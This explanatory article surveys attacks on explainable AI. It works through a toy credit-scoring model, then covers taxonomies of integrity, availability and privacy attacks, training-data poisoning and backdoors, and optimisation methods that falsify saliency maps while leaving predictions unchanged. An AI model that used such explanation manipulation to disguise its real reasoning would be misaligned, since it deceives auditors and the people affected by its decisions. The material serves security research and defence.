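# Attacks on Explainable AI: Integrity, Availability, and Privacy and Confidentiality

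## What is an explainable AI system, and what is there to attack?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that aims to show people why a model produced a particular output. A bank's credit model may reject a loan, or a hospital's image classifier may flag a tumour, based on millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Explanation methods summarise this computation in a form people can inspect, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most or a statement of what would have changed the outcome. Developers use these explanations to find faults, and people affected by a decision use them to challenge it. Explanations also give attackers a new target, which they can falsify, make useless, or search for confidential information about the model and the people in its data.

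Some models, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. Attacks mostly target post-hoc methods, which explain the predictions of a finished model, however complicated it is. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), point out that a post-hoc explanation comes from a second computation, which can diverge from what the model actually does. An adversary can exploit this gap so that the explanation does not match the prediction.

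An explainable AI (XAI) system consists of a model f and an explanation method g. The model takes an input x, which is a list of features, and returns a prediction f(x). The explanation method takes both the model and the input and returns an explanation g(f, x). This notation follows *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), which uses g(f, X) when the explanation covers a whole dataset X rather than one input. Many methods also need something else, such as a reference dataset or the training examples, which *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), includes in its formula as "additional resources". An attacker can therefore falsify an explanation by tampering with the input, the model, the explanation method or the reference data, but can also extract information just by reading the output.

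### A lender's model

Consider a lender who scores applicants on income, debt and years in their current job, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

s = 0.6 × income − 0.8 × debt + 0.2 × years − 0.1

and the lender approves the loan when s is at least 0. An applicant with the values (0.5, 0.6, 0.5) scores 0.30 − 0.48 + 0.10 − 0.10 = −0.18, so the lender refuses. Real credit models use many more features and are rarely this simple. The advantage of a toy formula is that a reader can check every explanation of it by hand.

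| Feature | Applicant's value | Weight | Contribution | Value that alone would bring approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.30 | 0.8 |
| Debt | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.48 | 0.375 |
| Years | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.10 | 1.4 (off the scale) |

The last three columns correspond to three kinds of explanation: a gradient, a feature attribution and a set of counterfactuals.

### Kinds of explanation

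A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes. The lender's gradient is its column of weights, (0.6, −0.8, 0.2), for every applicant, whereas a neural network's gradient varies with the input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to image classifiers. If an image classifier's score were linear, like the lender's, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. The paper extended this to deep networks by replacing the network, near one image, with its closest linear approximation, whose weights are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. A saliency map shows the size of this gradient at each pixel, so the bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. The calculation is very quick because it takes a single backward pass through the network, but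 it requires the network's parameters.

Raw saliency maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), works on a late layer of the network instead of on the pixels. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The resulting heatmap is coarser but more closely tied to the predicted class. Grad-CAM also needs access to the network's internals.

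A linear approximation can also come from queries alone. This is the principle of LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier. LIME generates many altered versions of the input (a text with some words removed, an image with some patches greyed out), asks the model for its prediction on each, and fits a simple model h to the answers, giving more weight to versions close to the original. Formally it picks the h that minimises

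L(f, h, π) + Ω(h)

where L measures how badly h imitates f, π weights the samples by closeness to x, and Ω penalises complexity so that a person can still read the result. The simple model h is a surrogate, meaning a model trained to imitate another. Its weights are the explanation. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, while one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes. An explanation can thus cost thousands of times as much computation as the prediction it accompanies.

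Attribution methods in the narrower, additive sense split a prediction into contributions that sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline, a neutral reference input. For the lender, the baseline (0, 0, 0) is an applicant with no income, no debt and no time in the job, who scores −0.1. The refused applicant scores −0.18, and the three contributions are +0.30, −0.48 and +0.10, which sum to −0.08, the difference between the two scores.

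The contributions depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a typical successful one at (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), who scores +0.04. The contributions become −0.06, −0.16 and 0, so income now counts against the applicant instead of in their favour. Both sets of numbers are correct for the comparison they make. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions like the choice of baseline. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This makes a false explanation harder to detect, because there is often no single true one to compare it with.

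SHAP is the best-known additive method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players. Reveal them to the model one at a time, credit each with the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, and average over every possible order. For feature i out of a set N of d features, this gives

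φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature whose effect grows when the model changes never loses credit. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The lender's +0.30, −0.48 and +0.10 are therefore SHAP values measured from zero.

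Exact SHAP values require 2ᵈ evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible for most models with more than about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, samples subsets of features and estimates the SHAP values by weighted regression. It needs only query access to the model and some background data to replace the features it hides. Like LIME, it queries the model on artificial inputs, some of which look unlike any real applicant.

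A counterfactual explanation gives no weights at all. It is a nearby input that would have received a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. To find one, they search for an input x′ that makes

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

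as small as possible, where y′ is the desired prediction and d the distance from the original, and they raise λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. Their suggested distance adds up the change in every feature, each divided by how much that feature usually varies, and so favours answers that alter only a few features. The measure requires data on the population. The search itself can proceed by queries, though access to gradients makes it much more efficient.

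The refused applicant could reach the boundary between refusal and approval, where s = 0, by lowering debt alone from 0.6 to 0.375, raising income alone to 0.8, or combining an income of 0.6 with a debt of 0.45. Increasing years in the job alone would not be enough, because the required value of 1.4 is off the scale.

A counterfactual that serves as advice is usually called recourse. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that the person can act on, such as income but not age. They propose that the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit should list such changes, for example cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. The same search can also find inputs that fool a model. Wachter and colleagues call the tiny alterations that make an image classifier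 mislabel a picture "a counterfactual by a different name". Baniecki and Biecek distinguish the two by purpose, since counterfactual explanations are meant to interpret the model and these alterations are meant to deceive it.

All of these are local explanations, which each explain one prediction. Global explanations summarise the model's behaviour over a dataset. To draw a partial dependence plot for debt, the lender sets debt to 0.1 in every record on file, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this for 0.2, 0.3 and so on. With the toy formula, the plot is a straight line of slope −0.8. The method requires a dataset and queries to the model, but not access to its internals. A global surrogate is a small, readable model that imitates f everywhere. Its fidelity is the share of inputs for which the two models give the same prediction.

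### Who relies on the explanation

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system by role, with a loan application as one example. The lender owns the model, and its developers rely on explanations to understand and improve it. The users are the loan officers who enter the data and pass on the result. They need explanations that let them tell a sensible score from a mistaken one and answer the applicant's questions.

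According to Wachter and colleagues, an explanation should help the applicant understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a different result next time. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) applied a similar test to credit decisions. Experts on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had to judge whether an explanation let the applicant exercise the right to contest an automated decision and check that it was lawful and fair.

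Past borrowers, whose records trained the model, never see the explanations and may not know that the lender used their data, but their privacy depends on what the explanations reveal. An auditor treats the explanations as evidence. For a loan model, *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) gives the auditor's concerns as data privacy, discrimination and financial fraud. An outside attacker, perhaps a rival lender or a data thief, wants only the information the explanations contain.

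These people do not all want the same thing. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, with adversarial ones, for which its standard example is a refused loan. A bank that expects the applicant to use the explanation in a complaint has little incentive to reveal how the model works and a strong incentive to offer reasons that nobody can dispute. The bank also controls the explanation, including choices like the baseline, so the attacker may be the owner of the system. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may also fear applicants who understand the model well enough to game it.

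One person can hold several roles. For example, an attacker might practise on explanations of their own applications, then use what they learned to decode a stolen report about somebody else. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers state separately who sends the query, whose data the explanation describes, and who the adversary is.

### What an attacker can see

White-box access means knowing the model's internals, which in the lender's case are the formula and its weights. Black-box access means only being able to submit applications and read the replies. The same terms describe explanation methods. A saliency map is a white-box method because it uses the network's parameters, and LIME is a black-box method because it uses only queries. A lender can run a white-box method on its own computers and send the result to someone who has only black-box access.

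That last case shows why the two labels are too coarse for XAI systems. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the labels conflate what the attacker knows about the model with what the system returns. For example, three lenders might all keep their formula secret. The first replies with "approved" or "refused", the second adds a counterfactual, and the third returns the gradient. All three services are black boxes in the usual sense, but a single reply from the third contains every weight in the formula. Oksuz and colleagues therefore describe an attack by its goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the form of the prediction, how the attacker gets the explanation, any extra data, and the number of queries. Queries must be counted carefully, since one request for a LIME explanation can trigger thousands of model evaluations on the lender's side.

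### What an attack can damage

Security researchers commonly classify attacks by their consequences. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists the usual classes for AI as integrity, availability and privacy. The survey treats confidentiality together with privacy, but this section defines them separately. Here is what each of the four properties means for the lender.

- Integrity means that applicants receive the decision and the reasons that the lender's model and explanation method really produce, so an attack on it might blame this refusal on a short time in the job instead of on debt, while the system appeared to work normally.
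- Availability means that loan officers and applicants can get usable decisions and explanations when they need them, so an attack on it might delay the explanations indefinitely or make them too erratic to act on.
- Confidentiality means that the lender's secrets stay with the lender, so an attack on it might hand a competitor the weights 0.6, −0.8 and 0.2.
- Privacy means that the system does not reveal facts about the people in its data, so an attack on it might show that a particular person was among the past borrowers, or how much debt an applicant declared.

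An XAI system outputs a prediction and an explanation of it, and an attack on integrity can target either. If the score of −0.18 and the refusal are correct but the explanation is false, checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Confidentiality and privacy both concern leaks, and many authors put them under one heading. Oksuz and colleagues study them together but observe that copying a model does not, strictly speaking, harm any individual's privacy. Copying a lender's formula harms the lender, who may have paid a great deal to develop it, while a privacy attack harms a borrower, who may no longer deal with the lender and may have no way of finding out.

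## Where does the three-way classification come from?

Computer security has long judged systems by their confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. Researchers brought these terms into machine learning in the 2000s, when the systems under attack were mostly spam filters and intrusion detectors, and the meanings shifted. They introduced integrity and availability first, in 2006, and had added privacy by 2014. In 2017, a six-cell table summarised the main attacks under all three headings. Surveys of explainable AI have since adopted part of the scheme.

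### Integrity and availability

Spam filters were an early target because spammers had an obvious reason to attack them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first work of this kind to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Such a filter resembles the lender's formula, with a weight for each word instead of each feature. The spammer misspells the words that count most heavily against the message and adds words common in legitimate mail.

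*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sets out a general classification of attacks on machine learning systems along three axes. Its main example is an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion.

- Influence is the attacker's means. A causative attack alters the training data and so changes what the system learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system, or analyses it offline, for weaknesses.
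- Specificity is the breadth of the attack. It ranges from targeted, where the attacker wants one particular intrusion to succeed, to indiscriminate, where any intrusion will do.
- Security violation is the harm. An integrity attack makes the system label intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable.

In one example of an availability attack, an adversary corrupts a detector's training data until the detector rejects many legitimate web connections. The administrator may then have to switch the detector off.

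Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied the two violations more closely to two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a harmful item that the system classifies as harmless, such as a spam message that reaches the inbox. A false positive is a harmless item that it classifies as harmful, such as an invoice that lands in the spam folder. Integrity attacks work through false negatives, and availability attacks usually work through false positives. With two options on each of three axes, the scheme has eight classes.

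They illustrated it with a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer prepares the filter for a future advertisement by first sending harmless messages built from the same words. The pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers words one at a time cannot tell these apart, so it learns to let both through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer pads spam with ordinary words, and the filter comes to associate those words with spam and starts to block normal mail. In an exploratory integrity attack, the spammer disguises a message without influencing the training. Their example of an exploratory availability attack is flooding somebody's inbox.

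The attacker's motive can differ between the two violations. A virus author wants the virus to get past the filter, while an unscrupulous merchant might want a security system to block a competitor's customers.

The 2010 paper also uses the axes to define a game between an attacker, who selects or alters data, and a defender, who chooses a training procedure. A cost function C(x, y, f(x)) measures the defender's loss when the system labels item x as f(x) and its true label is y. Influence determines the order of moves, since a causative attacker acts before training. The other two axes determine where costs are high. An integrity attack concentrates high costs on false negatives, and an availability attack concentrates them on false positives. A targeted attack confines them to a few items, while an indiscriminate one spreads them widely.

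The two papers distinguish integrity attacks from availability attacks differently. The 2006 definition of availability depends on the amount of damage, while the 2010 definition depends mainly on whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. Suppose an attack makes a filter pass every spam message but block no legitimate mail. This is a large-scale integrity attack under the 2010 definition, since every mistake is a false negative. It is arguably also an availability attack under the 2006 definition, because a filter that stops no spam is useless.

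The direction of an error, false negative or false positive, is only meaningful when there are two classes and one of them is harmful. Barreno and colleagues restricted their 2010 analysis to such cases and acknowledged that extending it to more classes was not straightforward. An image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign has made neither a false negative nor a false positive in the spam filter's sense. Errors in explanations can also lack a direction, as when the lender's system attributes a refusal to years in the job instead of debt. A definition based on the damage to the system's operation is therefore more useful for XAI.

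The type of damage also affects whether anyone notices the attack. Users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, as Barreno and colleagues observed in 2010, but an undetected failure can be even riskier. An integrity attacker generally depends on users continuing to trust the system, while an availability attacker can succeed even when users notice the attack.

### Privacy as a third violation

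The original scheme had no separate class for leaks. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues mentioned attacks that extract information about a learning system's internal state, but they treated discovering information as a method (the exploratory kind of influence) that an attacker might use to find an intrusion the detector permits.

Later versions of the taxonomy added a third violation, in which the attacker obtains information from the system and so compromises its secrecy or its users' privacy. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) credits Barreno and colleagues with the original taxonomy and Huang and colleagues with extending it. It gives the example of a biometric system, which recognises people by features such as fingerprints or faces. An attacker who recovers a client's stored template does serious harm without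 causing any misclassification, so neither of the two older classes covers this attack.

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) defined all three violations by their effects rather than by a particular kind of error. An integrity violation gives the attacker access to whatever the classifier protects, an availability violation denies legitimate users that access, and a privacy violation gives the attacker confidential information. They also expressed each violation as a quantity for the attacker to optimise. An integrity attacker might maximise the share of malicious samples that the system misclassifies, while a privacy attacker might try to recover one person's biometric trait with as few queries as possible.

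### The table in *Wild Patterns*

Biggio and Roli built on this work with a threat model that describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Together these define an optimisation problem:

D* ∈ arg max A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

D is the data the attacker starts with, Φ(D) is the set of altered versions the attacker can produce, and θ is what the attacker knows about the system. The function A measures how well an altered version D′ serves the attacker's goal. For a dishonest loan applicant, D is a truthful application, Φ(D) contains the falsified versions that would pass the lender's checks, and A could be the resulting credit score. For someone who wanted to ruin the lender's model, D would be a batch of training records and A would be the model's error rate.

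Biggio and Roli summarised the main attacks by the type of violation and the data that the attacker can manipulate, leaving out the axis of specificity. That data can be training data (the records from which the model learns) or test data (the inputs to the finished model).

| Attacker manipulates | Integrity | Availability | Privacy/confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | (empty) | Model extraction and model inversion |
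| Training data | Poisoning for specific errors, including backdoors | Poisoning to maximise error | (empty) |

The integrity column now covers misclassifications that leave the system's normal operation intact, and the availability column covers those that compromise it. The headings no longer refer to false negatives and false positives. The third column covers queries that reveal confidential information about the model or its users.

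Evasion means altering an input after training so that the system's output on it is wrong. The refused applicant in the lender example could falsely declare a debt of 0.375, just low enough for approval. Every other applicant would get the same decision as before, so this counts as a violation of integrity rather than availability.

The cell below evasion contains poisoning that aims at specific errors. Its best-known form is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. An attacker might corrupt a pretrained network and release it publicly, hoping that companies will build it into their products. Biggio and Roli give the example of a backdoored network that classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They also include attackers who change the trained model directly, so the row covers more than attacks on training data.

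Poisoning for availability aims to make the model as inaccurate as possible on all inputs. How much data this takes depends on the attacker's skill. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. Flipping the labels of about 40% of the training examples at random was enough to degrade the classifier. When the attacker started with examples that the model classified confidently, flipping about 30% had a comparable effect.

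They also report a theoretical limit. If an adversary can modify a fraction β of the training data, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε unless

β ≤ ε / (1 + ε)

For 90% accuracy, ε is 0.1 and the limit is about 9%, so a lender who needs that accuracy has no guarantee of it once an attacker controls a tenth of the past records.

The remaining occupied cell contains two attacks that work by querying the finished model. Model extraction copies the model, and model inversion reconstructs sensitive data, such as the face or fingerprint templates of a biometric system's users. The lender's stolen formula and a borrower's exposed debt would therefore both belong in this cell. Biggio and Roli add that leaks can help attackers prepare other attacks, because an attacker who knows little about a model can query it first to learn more.

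### The two empty cells

The attacks that would fill the two empty cells are possible. The cell for test data and availability had few entries from the start. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues left the half of the corresponding entry in their table for indiscriminate attacks blank, and in 2010 they filled it with the flooded inbox. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues described exploratory availability attacks as possible in some applications but not currently of interest.

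One reason is that altering one input normally spoils only one decision. As a counterexample, Papernot and colleagues describe images that make a self-driving car stop immediately. These could halt traffic on a whole highway, which is a denial of service. They argue that availability is ill defined for a model in isolation but makes sense for the system around it. By this reasoning, the cell looks empty only when researchers study the model by itself. An XAI system also has to compute explanations and deliver them to people, so an attacker has more to disrupt.

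For training data and privacy, Papernot and colleagues offer a different justification. They argue that while a model is in training, the confidentiality of the data depends on who can access the computers that hold it. This is an ordinary access control problem, and machine learning does not change it.

The argument does not cover an attacker who tampers with training in order to extract information later. Biggio and colleagues had already outlined such a case for a detector of malicious PDF files. The attacker poisons the training data by adding malicious PDFs with features that identify a particular author, then submits other PDFs with those features and checks whether the detector labels them malicious. The result may reveal something about who wrote the files in the training set. The cell that was empty in 2017 can now be filled, because more recent studies, summarised in *AI Security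 in the Foundation Model Era*, found that poisoning can make a model significantly more vulnerable to membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in the training data.

### The table redrawn for explainable AI

The *Wild Patterns* table does not cover explanations. Its rows are for attacks that alter test data or training data, but an attacker may also alter the explanation method g, which is neither.

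*A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues), a survey of more than 70 publications up to March 2024, divides the attacks by the role of the explanation. Attacks on XAI target the explanation, while XAI-enhanced attacks use it to cause false predictions or extract private information. With these two roles as rows and the three violations as columns, the table for XAI has six cells.

| Role of the explanation | Integrity | Availability | Privacy/confidentiality |
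|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An attacker alters a medical scan so that the explanation highlights the wrong region | An attacker floods the lender with requests, and loan officers cannot get explanations | An attacker recognises a past borrower in a counterfactual |
| Tool | An attacker uses a saliency map to choose which pixels to alter | A saboteur uses SHAP values to choose which feature to corrupt in the training records | A rival trains a copy of the lender's model on its explanations |

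The medical example comes from Pachl and colleagues. The altered scan receives the same diagnosis as the original, so nothing seems wrong, but a radiologist who relies on the highlighted region may take a biopsy from the wrong place. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker replaces x with a similar input x′ such that

f(x′) ≈ f(x) but g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x)

The prediction stays the same, but the explanation changes. An attacker can get the same effect without changing the input by replacing the model f with a manipulated version f′, or g with g′.

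Where the explanation is a tool for an integrity attack, the prediction changes instead. Gradients or perturbation-based explanations identify the pixels or features that matter most, and the attacker alters only those. According to Pachl and colleagues, this maintains a high success rate with fewer changes to the image. The attacker may also want the explanation to look normal afterwards:

f(x′) ≠ f(x) but g(f, x′) ≈ g(f, x)

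An attacker can therefore use an explanation to find the model's weak points and to disguise a false prediction.

Sometimes the explanation is both the target and the tool of an attack. In another of Pachl and colleagues' examples, an attacker manipulates the weights of a bank's fraud detector so that it classifies fraudulent transactions as legitimate. The manipulation also changes the LIME or SHAP explanations so that the fraud looks like normal activity. Pachl and colleagues list this among the attacks on XAI, but the attacker falsifies the explanation only to protect the false prediction.

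Both availability examples in the table are hypothetical, because Pachl and colleagues do not include an availability class. The examples apply Papernot and colleagues' definition for machine learning in general, in which an availability attack reduces the quality, speed or accessibility of the output. A flood of requests would make explanations slow or inaccessible. The saboteur attacks the quality of the predictions, using the explanations only to find where corrupted records would do the most damage. For the lender in the earlier example, that would be debt, which has the largest weight.

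The distinction between target and tool fits the third column less well, since an attacker can learn a secret from an explanation without changing anything. Pachl and colleagues therefore put every attack on privacy in the XAI-enhanced group. These attacks can still be usefully divided by whether the explanation contains the secret or is a clue to it. If the lender's method shows a refused applicant the record of a real borrower who got a loan, an attacker can combine that record with other information to identify the borrower. A rival who copies the model needs many explanations, none of which is a secret in itself.

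The access an attacker needs depends on the role of the explanation. Most published attacks on explanations assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, as a developer or malicious insider might. Attacks that use explanations to extract private information usually require only sending queries and reading the replies. Pachl and colleagues conclude that these XAI-enhanced attacks are more feasible.

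Researchers have not studied the two roles equally either. Pachl and colleagues list four papers that use counterfactuals to copy models or expose personal data, and only one that attacks the counterfactuals themselves.

### How standard the scheme is in XAI

The redrawn table combines ideas from several sources and has no evident founding paper. Surveys of XAI security each use some of the same categories but arrange them differently.

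Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, come closest to the full scheme. They reviewed more than 300 papers, selected 75 for their taxonomy and sorted them by what people want from explanations. One of their four objectives is the offensive use of explanations, which they split into attacks on the model's privacy and attacks on its "integrity and availability", so all three violations appear but two share a category. Attacks on the explanations themselves fall under another objective, the verification and robustness of explanations. They therefore separate attacks that use explanations from attacks that target them, though not in those words, and apply the three violations only to attacks that use explanations.

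Charmet and colleagues (2022), who surveyed explainable AI for cybersecurity, use four properties: fairness, integrity, privacy and robustness. Of the three standard terms, only availability is missing. Robustness partly overlaps with integrity, since both concern an explanation that changes when it should not. Fairness has no counterpart in the older scheme, which was based on the assumption that the attacker came from outside and the owner wanted the system to work properly. That assumption does not hold when a lender uses explanations to make a biased model look fair.

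Availability is the least established of the three classes in XAI. The *Wild Patterns* table leaves one of the two availability cells empty, Nadeem and colleagues merge availability with integrity, and neither Charmet and colleagues nor Pachl and colleagues include it. This limited coverage may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study. The class also poses a conceptual difficulty, which had already arisen in classifying attacks on machine learning in general.

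Papernot and colleagues add privacy to the classical triad and group the four properties in pairs. They pair confidentiality with privacy, as many authors do. They pair integrity with availability because both concern the model's outputs and attackers often violate them by the same methods. For example, an attacker who poisons the training set can cause a few chosen errors or a general collapse in performance, depending on how much of the data they change.

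The boundary between integrity and availability is uncertain, so the same attack can be classified as either. Papernot and colleagues discuss poisoning that lowers a classifier's overall accuracy under integrity, while Biggio and Roli assign poisoning that maximises test error to availability. The first view emphasises that the outputs are wrong, and the second that legitimate users can no longer rely on the system. Attacks on explanations raise the same question. If an attacker makes every explanation in a hospital slightly misleading, the explanations lose integrity, but doctors may trust them for months. If the explanations become obviously random, doctors will stop consulting them, and availability is lost even though the system still returns an explanation for every scan.

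Other schemes avoid the problem by classifying attacks on a different basis. NIST's *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 draft from the US standards agency, lists the techniques of evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks among its keywords. Papernot and colleagues use "oracle" for attacks that explore a model through queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* sorts attacks by whether they go from data to model, model to data, data to data, or model to model.

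## How can a small change to an input falsify its explanation?

An attacker who cannot modify a model or its explanation method may still control the input. Small changes to the input are enough for both integrity attacks described in the previous section: producing a false explanation for an unchanged prediction, and producing a false prediction with a normal-looking explanation.

### A function whose explanation flips

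Take a model with two features and the formula

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(100 x₂)

The sine term is a fine ripple that never adds or subtracts more than 0.1, so the output is always close to x₁. The ripple rises and falls so quickly, though, that its slope is steep. The gradient is

(1, 10 cos(100 x₂))

At x₂ = 0 the output is exactly x₁ and the gradient is (1, 10). A reader of this explanation would conclude that x₂ matters ten times as much as x₁ and that raising it raises the output. If x₂ moves to π/100, or about 0.0314, the sine is zero again and the output is unchanged, but the gradient becomes (1, −10). According to the new explanation, raising x₂ lowers the output.

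A saliency map that shows only the size of each gradient would look the same at both points. An attacker could change that map by stopping halfway, at x₂ ≈ 0.0157, where the gradient is (1, 0) and the map gives x₂ no importance. The output there is 0.1 higher, which the attacker can cancel by lowering x₁ by 0.1.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) argues that saliency maps correctly measure the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the network itself is fragile. The harm comes from how people use explanations. If the highlighted region of a medical scan moves when the scan has not visibly changed, a doctor who treats that region as a fact about the scan is relying on something the scan does not show.

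The lender's formula from the first section is linear, so its gradient is the same for every applicant and no change to an application can alter it. Each input's contribution does change, but only in proportion to the change in that input. For example, lowering the declared debt by 0.01 changes its contribution by 0.008. An attacker who wants a small change in the input to cause a large change in the explanation therefore needs a nonlinear model.

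### Searching for the change

Neural networks are too complicated for anyone to find the right alteration by algebra, so the attacker searches for it. Ghorbani and colleagues, who were among the first to attack explanations in this way, set up the search as an optimisation problem. For an image x, find the alteration δ that maximises

D( g(f, x), g(f, x + δ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, and with the same predicted class for x + δ as for x. D measures how much the explanation has changed, and ε keeps the alteration too faint to see.

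Their method starts from the original image and takes up to 300 small steps. At each step it calculates how changing each pixel would affect D, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases D. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the method brings it back within that limit. At the end it keeps the image with the largest D among those that the network still classifies as before.

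The choice of D depends on what the attacker wants. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that originally mattered most. Another moves the map's centre of mass, where a viewer tends to look, as far as possible across the image. A targeted version concentrates importance in a region the attacker picks. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the saliency map shifted from the truck to a cloud above it.

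Most image networks use the ReLU function, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore made up of linear pieces joined at sharp kinks. Within a piece the gradient is constant, as it is for the lender, which gives the search no direction to follow. To avoid this problem, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU during the search with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner. The attack still worked when they tested the finished images on the original network.

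"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested its attacks on 512 photographs from the ImageNet collection that a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. It attacked three explanation methods: simple gradients; integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input; and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network relative to a baseline. It compared the explanation maps before and after each attack by the rank correlation of all pixels and by the overlap between the 1,000 most important ones. The attacks sharply reduced both measures for all three methods, without changing any predicted label and with little effect on the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

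Random noise also changed which pixels ranked as most important. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels out of 255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of deception, because individual pixels swap ranks easily. The overall shape of the map is more informative, because noise left it largely intact while the attack on the centre of mass visibly moved it.

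The same weakness affects explanations based on training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a given prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues tested them on 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers. After an attack with ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the training images ranked as most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

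Large images are especially vulnerable because many tiny changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single nonlinear unit, q(w · x), which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curve q. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Suppose all d weights have equal size and their squares add up to 1. The sum in brackets is then √d, which is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 388 for a 224 × 224 one, so the same faint alteration has seven times the effect on the larger image. This fits their finding that the attack was less effective on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset than on ImageNet's.

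A single unit doesn't show the whole attack. Its gradient is always a multiple of w, so changing the input scales every feature's importance by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The input change that most affects the explanation also most affects the prediction. In deep networks, which combine many such units, the direction that most changes the explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction, so an attacker can alter the explanation without changing the prediction.

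### Why curvature makes the attack possible

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can make an explanation match almost any picture. Their best-known example is a photograph whose explanation, after the attack, displays the words "this explanation was manipulated". To get there, they look for an altered image x′ that minimises

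‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where t is the map they want and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The second term covers the probabilities of all classes, so the network's confidence has to remain steady as well as its answer.

For each of six explanation methods, researchers took 100 random pairs of ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair until its explanation resembled the other's. For instance, they altered an image of a dog so that its explanation resembled that of a cat image. Every classification stayed the same, and the network's output typically changed by only about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other network architectures.

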